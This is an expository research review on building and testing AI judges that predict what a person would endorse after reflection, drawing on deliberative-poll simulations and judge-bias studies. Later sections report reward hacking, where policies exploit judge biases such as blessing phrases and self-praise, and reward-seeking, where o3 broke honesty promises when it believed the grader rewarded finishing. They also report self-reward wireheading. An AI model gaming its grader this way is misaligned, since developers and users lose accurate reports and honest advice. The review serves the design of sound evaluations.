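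For several years, researchers have been asking language models to judge on behalf of a described individual. *Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?* (2024) describes giving the judge a person's profile and asking it which answer that person would prefer and how certain it is. The standard judge prompt in *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) even suggests that the judge speculate about a person's preferences if it knows nothing about that person.

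*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on pairs in which both answers were of good general quality but only one met a particular user's needs. The best score was 75.94 percent, by Gemini 3 Flash on questions about lifestyle and personal development. In the main test, however, judges did not see the user's profile. They did better than chance partly because what these users wanted overlapped with what people generally want. A plain judge can therefore look fairly good at predicting personal preferences without knowing anything about the person. If an endorsement judge scored 76 percent on such a test, the result would mean little without a plain judge's score on the same pairs.

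Adding personal information does not reliably help. Ma and colleagues found that pasting a user's raw history into the input made standard reward models less accurate, because they had never trained on such material. Zhang, Liu and August (2026), in *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, used profiles that a model had extracted from real users' conversations. AI judges marked 20 to 40 percent more of the profile details as relevant to an answer than human annotators did. People found personalized answers no better than generic ones in 54.6 percent of cases, while AI judges widely rated the personalized answers better. If the lender had once mentioned an interest in Italian cooking, an endorsement judge might give too much credit to an answer that brings it up.

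The annotators who marked the relevant details were hired for the task and were not the users, so they were guessing too. All of this work concerns what people prefer now, which should be easier to predict than what they would prefer after learning more.

### A judge that thinks again

Some recent judges, like the one in *CAMEL*, reconsider their own verdicts, and their developers call this reflection. Having CAMEL reconsider every verdict raised its average accuracy on three standard tests from 76.8 to 82.9 percent. *ReflectRM* (Qin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) has a judge write eight analyses of the same two answers. The judge uses the analysis with the highest confidence as a reference, compares the others with it, and takes a majority vote among those it considers better. With a small Qwen model, this raised average accuracy on four tests by 3.7 points.

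In both CAMEL and ReflectRM, the judge does the reconsidering, not the user. CAMEL's prompt lists safety, accuracy, relevance, comprehensiveness and helpfulness as things to consider, but not what the user might later think. Both methods train on existing preference labels, and neither uses a later rating from the person who received the advice.

Suppose the label in the loan example is A because a rater liked A immediately, but the lender would prefer B after a week. CAMEL's training uses two versions of each pair, one that starts with the verdict A and one that starts with B, and rewards the judge for finishing on the labeled answer in both. A judge that starts with B therefore earns its reward by switching to A. Its extra thinking has moved it away from the lender's considered view, but the benchmark counts the change as an improvement.

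A judge that checks its work may still be useful, because an endorsement judge needs accurate facts and checking makes it more likely to catch the false claim about nine in ten restaurants. But catching the error does not show how much this lender would care.

*Incoherent Values?* by Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) also tests models' own preferences. The researchers wrote seven versions of each of 100 statements, from least to most desirable, and had models choose between each version and a fixed alternative. A coherent model should choose a more desirable version at least as often as a less desirable one. The smallest GPT-5.4 model passed this test 25.3 percent of the time without reasoning and 58.2 percent with it. Reasoning made the model's own preferences more consistent, but this isn't evidence about how well it can predict anyone else's.

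### Controls for a convincing comparison

Suppose a developer runs several more prompts on the 1,000 pairs from the invented example. The developer keeps the model, answers and output format the same, and runs each pair in both orders.

| Prompt | Pairs on which it differs from the original plain prompt | What it controls for |
|---|---|---|
| The plain prompt, run again | 20 | The judge's own inconsistency |
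| The plain prompt, reworded | 50 | Sensitivity to wording |
| A prompt of equal length, without reflection | 60 | Extra text and imagining the person |
| "Which answer gives more honest, careful advice?" | 110 | A general preference for careful advice |
| The endorsement prompt | 120 | |

The equal-length prompt should resemble the endorsement prompt in everything except the reflection. For the loan, it might say:

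> Imagine that the person reads both answers once, at an ordinary pace, on the train home from work, and then puts their phone away. Which answer would they choose as the better reply to their message?

This keeps the scene, the person and the amount of text, but removes the week of thought. In the example, it produces half as many flips as the endorsement prompt, so reflection may account for some of the endorsement prompt's additional flips.

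The request for honest, careful advice is a harder test. If it and the endorsement prompt make the same change on 100 pairs, a plain judge with a better criterion could have provided most of what looked like a prediction of the lender's second thoughts. A developer might reasonably prefer that judge, because its prompt is shorter and involves no claim about what anyone will think next week. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) offers a template for this control. Each judge in that study evaluates the same pairs under a standard prompt, a strict one that treats any material error as grounds for rejection, and one that tells the judge to check the evidence first.

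The developer should also test paraphrases of the endorsement prompt. If three versions that all describe a week of thought produce flip rates of 4, 12 and 19 percent, the rates depend more on the wording than on the week of thought. Judgments from the different versions should agree with one another more often than they agree with judgments from the plain prompt.

A judge could still do well on these controls by treating every reflection prompt as a request for caution. The developer therefore needs pairs of answers for which different reflection conditions should favor different answers. *Multi-Crit* (2025), a test for judges of answers about images, has a useful design in which people label each pair separately for each criterion, so the same pair can have different winners. For an endorsement judge, the labels would come from people who had actually waited a week, seen the accounts or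 talked to their partner.

In the invented example, the endorsement prompt and the request for careful advice disagree on only 30 of the 1,000 pairs. Those are the pairs worth showing to real people again after a week, but 30 is too few to tell which prompt better predicts what people endorse. The developer would need to start with many more than 1,000 pairs.

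## Can language models predict how people's views change once they are informed?

Political scientists have long surveyed people before and after they learn about an issue, and in 2026 several research groups tested whether language models could reproduce the changes in their views. The models mostly did badly, though they usually had little information about the people they were imitating. No known published study has tested whether a model can predict how people will see personal advice after reflecting on it.

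### Surveys before and after deliberation

Political scientist James Fishkin developed the deliberative poll in the 1980s. Organizers survey a random, representative sample of the public about policy proposals. They give participants balanced briefing materials, put them into small discussion groups and let them question competing experts. Then they ask the same questions again. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) describes the goal as learning what the public would think if it had the time and resources to consider an issue more deeply. A deliberative poll combines three of the reflection conditions in the loan example: more facts, discussion and some extra time.

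People's answers also change without any deliberation. In *Beyond Polarization*, Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026) studied two large online polls with control groups that answered the before and after surveys but received no materials and joined no discussions. The control groups' answers still generally moved closer together. A before-and-after difference therefore includes some change that would have happened without new information.

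Goyal and colleagues also ranked participants on each question by their level of support, before and after deliberation. Deliberation changed the ranking more than just answering the question twice did, on 97 percent of the questions in one poll and 93 percent in the other. The average can stay the same even when individual views change. If one person's support for a proposal rises from 3 to 7 on a ten-point scale and another's falls from 7 to 3, a model that predicts no change gets the average right but is wrong about both people. Most tests of language models compare averages, but an endorsement judge has to predict what a particular person will think.

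### An early attempt to predict slow judgments

Researchers were trying to predict people's considered judgments before chat assistants existed. In the slides *Predicting Slow Judgment*, Evans describes an agent that takes the action with the highest approval after slow judgment, much like Christiano's Arthur. Collecting enough data was difficult because each slow judgment can take hours of someone's time. *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues, 2018) proposed collecting many quick judgments and a few slow ones, then training a program on both to predict the slow ones.

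More than 800 people gave about 25,000 judgments on two tasks. In the first, they estimated quantities to answer questions such as whether a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kilograms, without looking anything up. They had 15 seconds to answer, another 60 to revise their answer and another 180 to revise it again. In the second, they judged whether politicians' statements were true and could search the web, with periods of 30, 90 and 360 seconds.

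People often began at 50 percent and became more confident with time. Confident quick judgments were less likely to change. Slow judgments were more accurate than quick ones, but by less than the researchers had hoped.

The programs did only modestly better than guessing. On the political statements, always predicting 50 percent gave a mean squared error of 0.137, where lower is better, and the best ordinary program reached 0.123. It relied on other people's judgments of the same statement and ignored the wording of the question and the identity of the person. Knowing the facts was more useful on these statements than anything the programs learned about individuals. A program that had the correct answer, and predicted how people typically respond to true or false statements, reached 0.112.

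Half the participants answered five questions or fewer, so Evans and colleagues could hardly distinguish differences between people from noise. They concluded that their dataset was unlikely to be a good test and recommended collecting far more judgments per person. Modern language models remove one of the obstacles Evans and colleagues described, because the models can interpret the questions and answer many of them correctly, but they still need evidence about the person whose views they are predicting.

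### America in One Room

America in One Room was a deliberative poll of 526 registered American voters in 2019. In *Before You Poll with LLMs*, Wali and Tayyab (2026) created a persona for each participant, which is a prompt that tells a model to answer as someone with that participant's party, age, race, income and nine other attributes. The models answered questions on a scale from 0 to 10, then answered them again with the poll's briefing materials in the prompt.

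GPT-5.1 answered all 72 questions for all 526 personas. Gemini 2.0 Flash answered 20 questions for all 526, and three other models answered 20 questions for 100 personas. The clearest failures were on five items about the opposing party, such as "They just don't know enough."

| Who answered | Personas | Average shift on the five items |
|---|---|---|
| Real participants | | −0.21 |
| GPT-5.1 | 526 | +0.50 |
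| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 526 | −1.36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100 | −1.04 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100 | −1.42 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 100 | +0.02 |

Wali and Tayyab treat a positive shift as growing hostility. By that measure, people became slightly less hostile, while GPT-5.1's personas became more hostile and DeepSeek's hardly changed. The other three models' personas became less hostile, but by five to seven times as much as people did.

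The averages exaggerate that last error because one of the five items, on whether the other party's supporters have good reasons for their views, is favorable to that party. People's agreement with it rose by 1.01 points, which the average includes as an increase in hostility. Reversing this item changes the average shift to −0.62 for people, −1.31 for Gemini and +0.53 for GPT-5.1. Gemini's shift is then about twice as large as people's, and GPT-5.1's is still in the wrong direction.

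Some of the remaining error may come from the survey's wording. It called the opposing party's supporters "those people", which participants understood from context but a model might not. When Wali and Tayyab named the party and left out independents, Gemini's shift shrank to −0.34 and GPT-5.1's to +0.24. When they asked the same personas about their own party, both shifts changed direction, to +0.42 for Gemini and −1.09 for GPT-5.1. Wali and Tayyab think the models fall back on stereotypes of partisans instead of reasoning from the briefing, though they acknowledge that they cannot establish the cause from the answers alone.

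In a control experiment, Wali and Tayyab replaced the briefing with Wikipedia articles about the history of pasta, gardening and chess. Both GPT-5.1 and Gemini shifted by −0.75 on the items about the opposing party. Wali and Tayyab emphasize that GPT-5.1 no longer became more hostile, which suggests that political content had triggered the hostility. But the control also shows that these models can appear to change their minds without relevant information. If irrelevant text accounts for −0.75, the briefing itself moved Gemini by only −0.61 and GPT-5.1 by +1.25.

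The same thing could happen to an endorsement judge. If a developer adds the brother's accounts to the prompt and the verdict on the loan changes, the content of the accounts may not be the reason. The developer should also try an irrelevant document of the same length, such as the accounts of a business unconnected to the brother.

GPT-5.1 did much better on average on the 47 policy questions, where its mean shift was within 0.04 points of people's. But shifts in opposite directions cancel out in that average, and GPT-5.1 moved the wrong way on 12 of the 47 questions. It also changed individual answers far too little. About 48 percent of people's answers to policy questions moved by at least two points, compared with 8 percent of GPT-5.1's. Some of the change in people's answers is probably inconsistency rather than reflection, but a judge that predicts so little individual change will miss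 many people who do reconsider.

The comparison was not quite fair to the models, because the participants also talked to one another and heard from experts, while the personas only read. Adding a simulated discussion reduced the number of items on which GPT-5.1 moved the wrong way from four of the five to one, but it made Gemini overshoot even more.

### The Shin-Kori reactors

In 2017 South Korea held a deliberative poll on whether to resume or halt construction of two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. Among participants who chose a side, support for resuming was 57.0 percent at the start, 59.3 percent after they had studied the issue and 59.2 percent after a three-day session of deliberation. Although these figures changed little, the share of undecided participants fell from 35.8 to 3.3 percent. The organizers did not release individual answers from the later surveys, so the published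 data don't show how many people switched sides.

In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) built 498 personas from real respondents' answers to the first survey. Each persona consisted of an age, sex, province, occupation and party affiliation. The personas chose a side, read short summaries of the case for each side, chose again, and then debated in groups of six for three rounds. In a separate run, each persona wrote its three contributions alone and saw only its own earlier ones.

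| Percentage for resuming, among those choosing a side | At the start | After information | After discussion | After writing alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real panel | 57.0 | 59.3 | 59.2 | |
| GPT-6-sol | 47.0 | 41.0 | 44.2 | 45.8 |
| GPT-6-luna | 69.5 | 63.3 | 45.0 | 47.6 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 43.2 | 38.6 | 49.1 | 47.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 | 28.7 | 34.0 | 30.6 | 27.9 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 51.4 | 34.7 | 36.9 | 45.6 |
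| Qwen 3.8 Flash | 89.0 | 61.4 | 43.0 | 48.6 |

All six models ended with majorities for halting construction, while the real panel favored resuming it. Predicting no change from the panel's first survey would have missed the final result by 2.2 points, while the closest model missed it by 10.1 points. Jang and colleagues also told each persona which side the real respondent had first taken. This brought the closest model to within 5.4 points, but mostly because personas stayed on the side they had been given.

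The discussion itself had little to do with the changes, since simulated citizens changed their answers almost as often when they wrote alone and could not see one another's arguments. Between reading the summaries and the end of the debate, 14 percent of GPT-6-sol's personas changed their answer, compared with 12 percent when they wrote alone. The figures were 34 and 35 percent for GPT-6-luna, and 28 and 18 percent for DeepSeek, which had the largest difference. In a related experiment on other policy questions, 16 percent of GPT-6-sol's answers changed even when the researchers only repeated the survey.

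Jang and colleagues then gave personas an argument against their current position and varied only its supposed source. With GPT-6-sol, 93 percent switched sides when the prompt presented the argument as the persona's own previous statement. With no source, 75 percent switched. When the argument came from an expert, 34 percent did, and when it came from another participant, 18 percent. Personas simulated by the other models also responded most to arguments presented as their own.

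This is a warning about the "discussion with others" condition. In the loan example, the lender's partner says that the household can live on one salary. An endorsement judge might give the partner's statement too little weight because it comes from someone else, and give too much weight to a story the judge has just written about the lender's week of reflection.

When Jang and colleagues asked the models directly, without a persona, all six correctly answered that the panel had recommended resuming construction, so a lack of knowledge about the outcome does not explain their failure. A model can therefore give different answers when asked what people concluded and when asked to act as those people. For advice, a developer could ask the judge how people in the lender's position usually come to feel instead of having it play the lender. This test cannot show that the direct question would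 work better, however, because recalling a famous result is easier than predicting an unknown one.

Each model correctly identified the more supportive group in 17 to 21 of the 21 comparisons where two groups of real respondents differed by more than five points in the first survey. This counts in the models' favor because an endorsement judge also has to compare rather than predict exact percentages. But the result covers only people's initial opinions, and in the same study's tests on other Korean policy questions, no model ordered most of the group differences correctly.

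### One person and one argument

Reddit's ChangeMyView forum offers a test closer to an endorsement judge's task. People post an opinion, others argue against it, and the poster marks any reply that changed their mind. Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, collected 3,016 pairs of replies, each with one that changed the poster's mind and one that did not. Eight models judged every reply separately. The best, GPT-5.5, was right about 59 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

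The kind of mistake the models made depended heavily on whether the researchers told them to answer as the poster or to predict the poster's reaction as an outside observer. Every model predicted less change as an observer. When Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite answered as the poster, 38 percent of its judgments wrongly predicted a change of mind and 8 percent missed a real one. When it answered as an observer, 9 percent wrongly predicted a change and 38 percent missed one. A prompt asking which answer "this person" would endorse resembles the observer prompt, so it may lead a judge to underestimate how often people change their minds.

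People and models also responded differently to some features of a reply. Longer replies and replies with links were more persuasive to both. But people were persuaded more often by replies that introduced new material, while models favored replies that stayed close to the original post. Confident language helped persuade people but made no significant difference to models. The models agreed with one another more than with the posters, so averaging several models' verdicts would probably not remove their shared errors.

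Chen and colleagues gave the models no personal information beyond the post itself, and their labels are imperfect because a poster may be partly persuaded by a reply without marking it. Still, the models predicted individual people's recorded reactions to particular arguments on the forum only slightly better than chance.

In *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?*, Proma, Druckman and colleagues (2026) did give 12 open models some personal information, namely the demographics and personality scores of 341 people from an earlier experiment. Those people had rated statements about immigration or oil and fuel, seen other participants' ratings, and had a chance to revise their own. The researchers took the models through the same steps in the role of each person. The models changed their answers more than people did, and their changes correlated only weakly with those of the people they were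 imitating. Half the models reasoned before answering, but this did not solve the problem. However, all 12 were much weaker than the leading models of 2026.

Other simulated people change their views too little. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) found a lack of attitude change in *digital twins*, which are models given data about particular real individuals. People with more extreme opinions changed less, as one would expect if they were surer of themselves, but the twins showed the opposite pattern. Because some models predict too much change and others too little, a developer cannot fix an endorsement judge with one standard correction.

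### Does knowing more about the person help?

The strongest evidence for the models comes from a study with much richer personal data. Park, Zou and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each, then had a language model use the interviews to answer survey questions as each person. *Identity from the Outside* (2026), a later review of such simulations, reports that these personas scored 85 percent, compared with about 70 percent for personas based only on demographics.

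The 85 percent is the model's accuracy divided by the share of their own answers that participants repeated when they retook the survey two weeks later. If people repeated 80 percent of their answers, for example, a score of 85 percent would mean that the model matched 68 percent. This correction is sensible, and an endorsement judge needs a similar one, because no judge can reliably predict a choice that the person would make differently from one week to the next.

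The improvement over demographics suggests that more detailed personas would have made the models' predictions in the deliberative polls more accurate. A model can't learn from thirteen attributes why someone distrusts the other party, or from five what someone fears about a reactor, but it might from a long interview. Blair and colleagues' reflective conversations had a similar benefit.

But Park and colleagues tested whether a model could reproduce opinions people already held, not how those opinions would change. The difference matters because a persona can start with a plausible opinion and still move in the wrong direction, as GPT-5.1's policy answers in America in One Room show. A more informative experiment would interview people before a deliberative poll, give models the interviews and the briefing materials, and compare each person's predicted changes with their real ones.

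### Informing people instead of predicting them

Hewitt and colleagues studied a related question, whether talking with a model changes people's minds the way deliberation does. They asked 4,088 Americans for their views on policy proposals, had them chat with one of six models for about ten minutes, and asked again. The 65 proposals came from four earlier deliberative polls. A control group chatted about travel.

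Proposals that had gained support in the deliberative polls also tended to gain support in the chats. This pattern did not appear in the control group, so it came from discussing the issue. The models apparently supplied facts and arguments that moved people in roughly the same directions as briefing materials, experts and other citizens had.

People did the reconsidering themselves, so this does not show that a model could have predicted those changes. But it suggests a cheaper way to collect considered judgments. A developer could show someone two answers, let them discuss the decision with a model for ten minutes, and then ask which answer they prefer. The developer could use those judgments to train an endorsement judge or test its predictions.

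This method risks persuading people instead of informing them. The deliberative polls narrowed the average gap between Democrats and Republicans by 0.31 points on a ten-point scale, but the chats left it practically unchanged. Hewitt and colleagues suggest the models may have told people what they wanted to hear. They also say developers should not use their benchmark as a training target, since a model could produce the same changes in opinion by very different means.

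### From political opinions to personal advice

Political opinions may be an especially hard case. The models' worst errors in America in One Room were about how people see the opposing party, where models have plenty of stereotypes to draw on. There is no party line on whether to lend money to a brother. Some advice also depends mainly on facts that are easy to check, like the television features that determined later satisfaction in RLHS. An endorsement judge chooses between two answers, whereas models in the polling studies had to place an opinion on a scale or predict a percentage.

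Advice is harder in other ways. The briefing materials in a deliberative poll contain most of what participants will learn, while a judge of the loan has to guess what the accounts show and what the partner will say. Errors about individuals can cancel out in a poll's average, but not in advice to a single user. A deliberative poll also lasts a few days, while some of the reflection that matters for advice takes years.

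The tests probably underestimate what current models can do, because Jang and colleagues turned reasoning off, as did Wali and Tayyab for GPT-5.1. Pan and colleagues found that reasoning made judges far better at following a rule. When Wali and Tayyab had Gemini reason step by step, its answers no longer moved in the wrong direction on any of the five items, but they still moved much too far.

Predicting too much change matters because people often don't change their minds. Suppose 100 people prefer answer A immediately, and 20 of them would prefer B after a week. An endorsement judge predicts that 30 will switch and is right about 12 of them, twice the number expected by chance. It is still wrong about 26 people, the 18 who didn't switch as predicted and the 8 switchers it missed. Predicting that nobody would switch would have been wrong about only 20. A developer should therefore compare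 an endorsement judge with a prediction of no change, as well as with a plain judge.

Some errors in these tests also went consistently in one direction, so a reward model could not average them out. All six models in the Korean study finished on the side of halting construction, and GPT-5.1's personas became more hostile whether they were Democrats, Republicans or independents. If an endorsement judge similarly predicted that everyone would become more cautious after a week, it would train the policy to discourage even loans that the lenders would still be glad they had made.

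## Do the judgments follow what an answer says or how it is worded?

An empty phrase in an answer can change a judge's verdict, much as an article about the history of pasta changed the answers of simulated voters. The grader that Sharma and colleagues used sometimes labeled identical advice differently because one answer added "but you know best". An endorsement judge may be especially prone to this mistake because its prompt is about thinking things over, and phrases such as "take your time" and "you know your situation best" sound similar. If the judge rewards that similarity, a policy can add such phrases to any advice.

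To detect the problem, the developer has to keep the question fixed and change the answer. Rewording the judge's prompt won't reveal it, because the judge may overvalue the phrase however the prompt is worded.

### A two-by-two test

For the loan, the developer writes one answer with good advice, which asks what the lender could afford to lose, and one with poor advice, which recommends lending everything. The developer then makes a second version of each answer by adding "You know your brother best, so take your time with this." The endorsement judge scores all four versions from 0 to 1. The developer repeats this for a few hundred requests and averages the scores. The averages below are invented.

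| | Without the phrase | With the phrase | Gain from the phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good advice | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.15 |
| Poor advice | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| Gain from better advice | 0.20 | 0.10 | |

Better advice raises the score by 0.15 on average, and the phrase raises it by 0.20. The judge scores good advice higher than poor advice in both columns, so a developer who compared only answers written in the same style would find nothing wrong. But poor advice with the phrase scores 0.60, higher than the 0.55 for good advice without it.

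The table also suggests what a policy would learn. A policy that starts with poor advice in plain wording can gain 0.20 by improving the advice or 0.25 by adding the phrase. The phrase is also easier to learn, because the same wording fits almost every request. Once the policy has added it, improving the advice gains only 0.10 instead of 0.20.

Some of the gain from the phrase may be justified, because some people may, on reflection, value an adviser who acknowledges that the decision is theirs. The developer can measure this by asking people to rate the same versions after a week, with each person seeing only one version. If the phrase adds 0.05 to their considered ratings, 0.15 of the judge's 0.20 gain is bias.

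The phrase also makes the answer longer, so the test needs a version with a neutral sentence of the same length, such as "Restaurants differ a good deal in their size, location and menu." The developer should try a dozen respectful phrases, since a judge may overvalue only some of them, and have readers confirm that none changes the advice.

### Biases that researchers have measured

No known published study has run this test on an endorsement judge, but researchers have run similar ones on plain judges. *Judging the Judges* (2026) used pairs in which one answer was a padded version of the other. Three judges scored between +0.24 and +0.44, where positive numbers mean a preference for the longer answer. GPT-4o was nearly neutral at −0.04, and a Claude model slightly preferred the shorter answer, at −0.12.

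A judge could reject the padded answers in these pairs because they are padded or just because they are long. To separate the two explanations, the study included pairs in which the shorter answer was cut off and the longer one was complete. Every judge chose the complete answer at least 88 percent of the time. The Claude model and GPT-4o were therefore responding to content, while the other three also favored longer answers even when the extra length added nothing.

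Part of the preference for length comes from people. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites an estimate based on two public collections of human preferences. A language model that applied the principle of preferring longer answers matched about 57 percent of people's choices in each, compared with about half for guessing. Longer answers often contain more useful information, so some of this preference is reasonable. But a reward model trained on such choices can learn to reward length even when it adds nothing.

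Length is the easiest bias to measure, but there are others. *BiasScope* (2026) describes an automated search for them, which found that a small Mistral model preferred answers that were more engaging, dramatic or complete than the question required. In one example, the judge first chose an answer for being concise, then reconsidered and switched to a more detailed one, so asking a judge to think again can strengthen a bias.

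Reward models can also undervalue wording that people like. In *Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025), 480 people rated replies to requests that might be harmful. GPT-4o had written five replies to each request, ranging from a flat refusal to full help. One kind, partial compliance, sounded cooperative but was deliberately too vague to act on. It reduced negative reactions by more than half compared with flat refusals, yet the six reward models tested undervalued it.

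The replies differed in content as well as tone, so this experiment can't isolate the effect of wording. Participants also rated each reply immediately. They might think less of a vague answer a week later, after realizing how little it had told them. If so, the reward models' lower scores would be closer to the participants' considered view. Only ratings made after reflection could show whether this happens.

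Reward models may also favor sycophancy and confident language, the two features that *Reward Bias Substitution* describes as most closely tied to length. An endorsement prompt could reverse the preference for confidence, because hedges such as "this is a difficult decision" sound more reflective. The judge would then overvalue doubt instead of certainty, which would not improve the advice.

### How training amplifies a bias

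A bias that changes few verdicts can still have a large effect on a policy, because training searches for whatever raises the score. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, describe a judge's score as

score = true quality + bias + noise

Under their definition, reward hacking occurs when the bias term keeps rising while true quality stays level or falls. Developers normally can't see this because they observe only the total.

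Researchers added known biases to an AI judge. Qwen3.5-27B scored each answer against a rubric of written criteria. A second copy of the same model checked for one surface feature and added 0.5 to the score if the feature was present. The features were particular words, a fixed format, praise for the answer itself, and blessing phrases. The researchers trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on each of these rewards, using one dataset about following instructions and one about health.

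The policy learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight combinations. In every run but one, use of the feature rose by at least 40 percent in the first 100 steps after exploitation began. On a health test, the model trained without a bonus scored 47.4. The model rewarded for blessing phrases scored 43.2, barely above its score of 42.8 before training, and the model rewarded for praising itself scored 36.1. The bonus was large, since the researchers counted an answer as successful if it scored above 0.5 without the bonus. A gain of 0.20, as in the invented table, would probably have a weaker effect.

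Blessing phrases are the closest of these features to "take your time with this". The policy exploited them on health questions but not on instruction-following tasks, probably because it rarely produced them there, so the bonus had little chance to reinforce them. Exploitation also tended to start earlier when the feature already appeared in good answers. On the instruction tasks, the policy began exploiting favored words at about step 116 and self-praise at about step 478. Good advisers often say "it's your decision", so a policy trained on personal advice would probably learn early that the phrase is rewarded.

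Some of the damage was hard to detect with another AI judge. On Arena-Hard, a general test in which a language model compares answers, the model rewarded for blessing phrases scored 10.7 and the one trained without a bonus scored 10.6. Wang and colleagues suspect that the test's judge shares some of the preferences the policy had learned to satisfy.

### Exploiting an ordinary judge

Wang and colleagues added their biases deliberately, but ordinary judges also have biases that nobody added. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) trained a small Qwen model to answer medical and scientific questions, using rewards from a single judge. Each question had its own rubric, and the judge decided which criteria an answer met. A panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) checked those decisions but did not influence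 training.

At regular intervals, the researchers looked at the criteria for which the policy had just started to receive credit. They calculated the share that all three panel members rejected, weighting each criterion by its importance.

| Judge used in training | Medical questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weaker) | Rose from 39 to 65 percent | Rose from 63 to 75 percent |
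| GPT-OSS-120B (stronger) | Stayed between 15 and 21 percent | Stayed between 19 and 28 percent |

By the end of training with the weaker judge, most of the new credit was undeserved. Policies two and four times as large showed the same pattern on medical questions. The stronger judge made about a seventh as many mistakes, but of the same kinds and in nearly the same proportions. Both judges gave credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, when it only implied a required statement, or when it mentioned the right topic without making the required point. An endorsement judge could make the last mistake by crediting an answer that says "think about what you can afford" but still recommends lending everything.

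A judge that applies its criteria correctly can still reward worse answers. When a panel of three models used the medical rubrics, they preferred the model trained with the stronger judge to the original on 85.8 percent of questions. When the same three models gave an overall judgment without the rubrics, they preferred the original on 78.4 percent. Training had made the answers more complete, but also much longer and less accurate.

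Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the cause is how the rubrics were weighted. About 90 percent of the weight was on things an answer should contain, and under 9 percent was on errors and other things it should avoid. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes one result of this imbalance. A criterion for recommending a doctor's visit is meant to encourage safe advice, but a policy can satisfy it by adding the same disclaimer every time. A criterion such as "respect the person's right to decide" would have the same weakness.

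Developers who use a language model to write their criteria should expect this problem too. *RubricArmor* (2026) presents two cases where a poor answer earned full reward under a rubric that a model wrote directly from the request.

### Policies that write for the judge

A policy can exploit a judge's bias without a concept of a judge, because training makes rewarded phrases more likely regardless of why they were rewarded. A capable policy might also work out what the judge rewards and write to match. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, calls the first reward hacking and the second reward-seeking, and explains that either can occur without the other. For example, a model that could cheat on a programming test but refrains because a grader would probably notice is reward-seeking but not reward hacking. It behaves as intended, but it loses its reason to do so when nobody is grading.

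*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) describes an experiment by Apollo Research and OpenAI. An honest model and a reward-seeking one behave identically whenever the grader rewards honesty, so the researchers trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In the first copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and in the second copy's, these preferences were reversed. The first copy should be more honest if the model follows its developers, and the second if it follows the grader.

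Both sets of documents had to mention both parties. In early trials with documents about only one party, models assumed that the other party wanted the same thing, so the researchers couldn't tell whom the models were trying to please.

The researchers applied this method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. In one test, the model had promised its supervisor that it would be honest but could finish a programming task only by breaking the promise.

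| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40 percent | 24 percent | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87 percent | 9 percent | 78 points |

The later version's honesty depended much more on its estimate of the grader's preferences. The models also increasingly followed the grader's preferences on 14 coding tests of neutral style choices, such as which quotation marks to use. Training another model, gpt-oss-120b, to cheat on tests raised its average shift toward the grader's preferences from 33 to 86 percentage points.

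These experiments involved programming, where a grader's criteria are often easy to guess, and o3's usual safety training might have changed the result. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), a forum post, describes an attempt to repeat the experiment with Olmo 3, an open model, that did not reproduce the effect.

A reward-seeking policy could aim for what an endorsement judge predicts the lender would endorse, rather than what the lender would actually endorse on reflection, even when it had reason to think the prediction was wrong. A developer could check for this by adapting the method of Højmark and colleagues. The developer would give one copy of the policy text saying that the judge rewards deferential phrases while users prefer plain advice, and give another copy text saying the reverse.

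### A model that sets its own reward

Small accidents can determine what a judge rewards when no outside standard corrects it. In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas* (Zhong, 2026), a small model, Qwen3.5-2B, answered 2,400 questions, mostly about itself, and gave each answer a reward from 0 to 9. The prompt included no criteria for choosing the reward. Training then made highly rated answers more likely. Because the same model wrote and rated the answers, its standards could change along with its behavior.

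Zhong ran this training 60 times, half with a prompt inviting the model to shape itself and half with a plain request for a grade. Every run started from the same model and used the same questions in the same order, but the resulting models behaved very differently. Before training, the model always identified itself as Qwen3.5 and denied having feelings. Afterwards, some versions claimed to be other models or "the Guardian Angel of China", and many claimed to have feelings, though many also answered yes to almost any question. One version talked constantly about loving the universe, another produced strings of hyphenated nonsense, and a third praised its own work as "a full Band 10/10".

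That last version had learned to raise its score without improving its answers. Africa and Ting's *Does self-evaluation enable wireheading in language models?* studies this behavior, called wireheading, in which a model manipulates the measurement of its performance instead of doing the task better.

Zhong calls the experiment a toy project, and a normal endorsement scheme would be much less likely to drift like this, because its judge would answer a definite question about a person and would usually stay fixed while the policy changed. But if a developer used the policy as its own judge, or kept retraining the judge on its own predictions, the phrase "would endorse on reflection" might not keep the judge's standard from changing. The experiment also shows why a developer should repeat a training run before concluding that a prompt caused a particular style.

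### Using several judges

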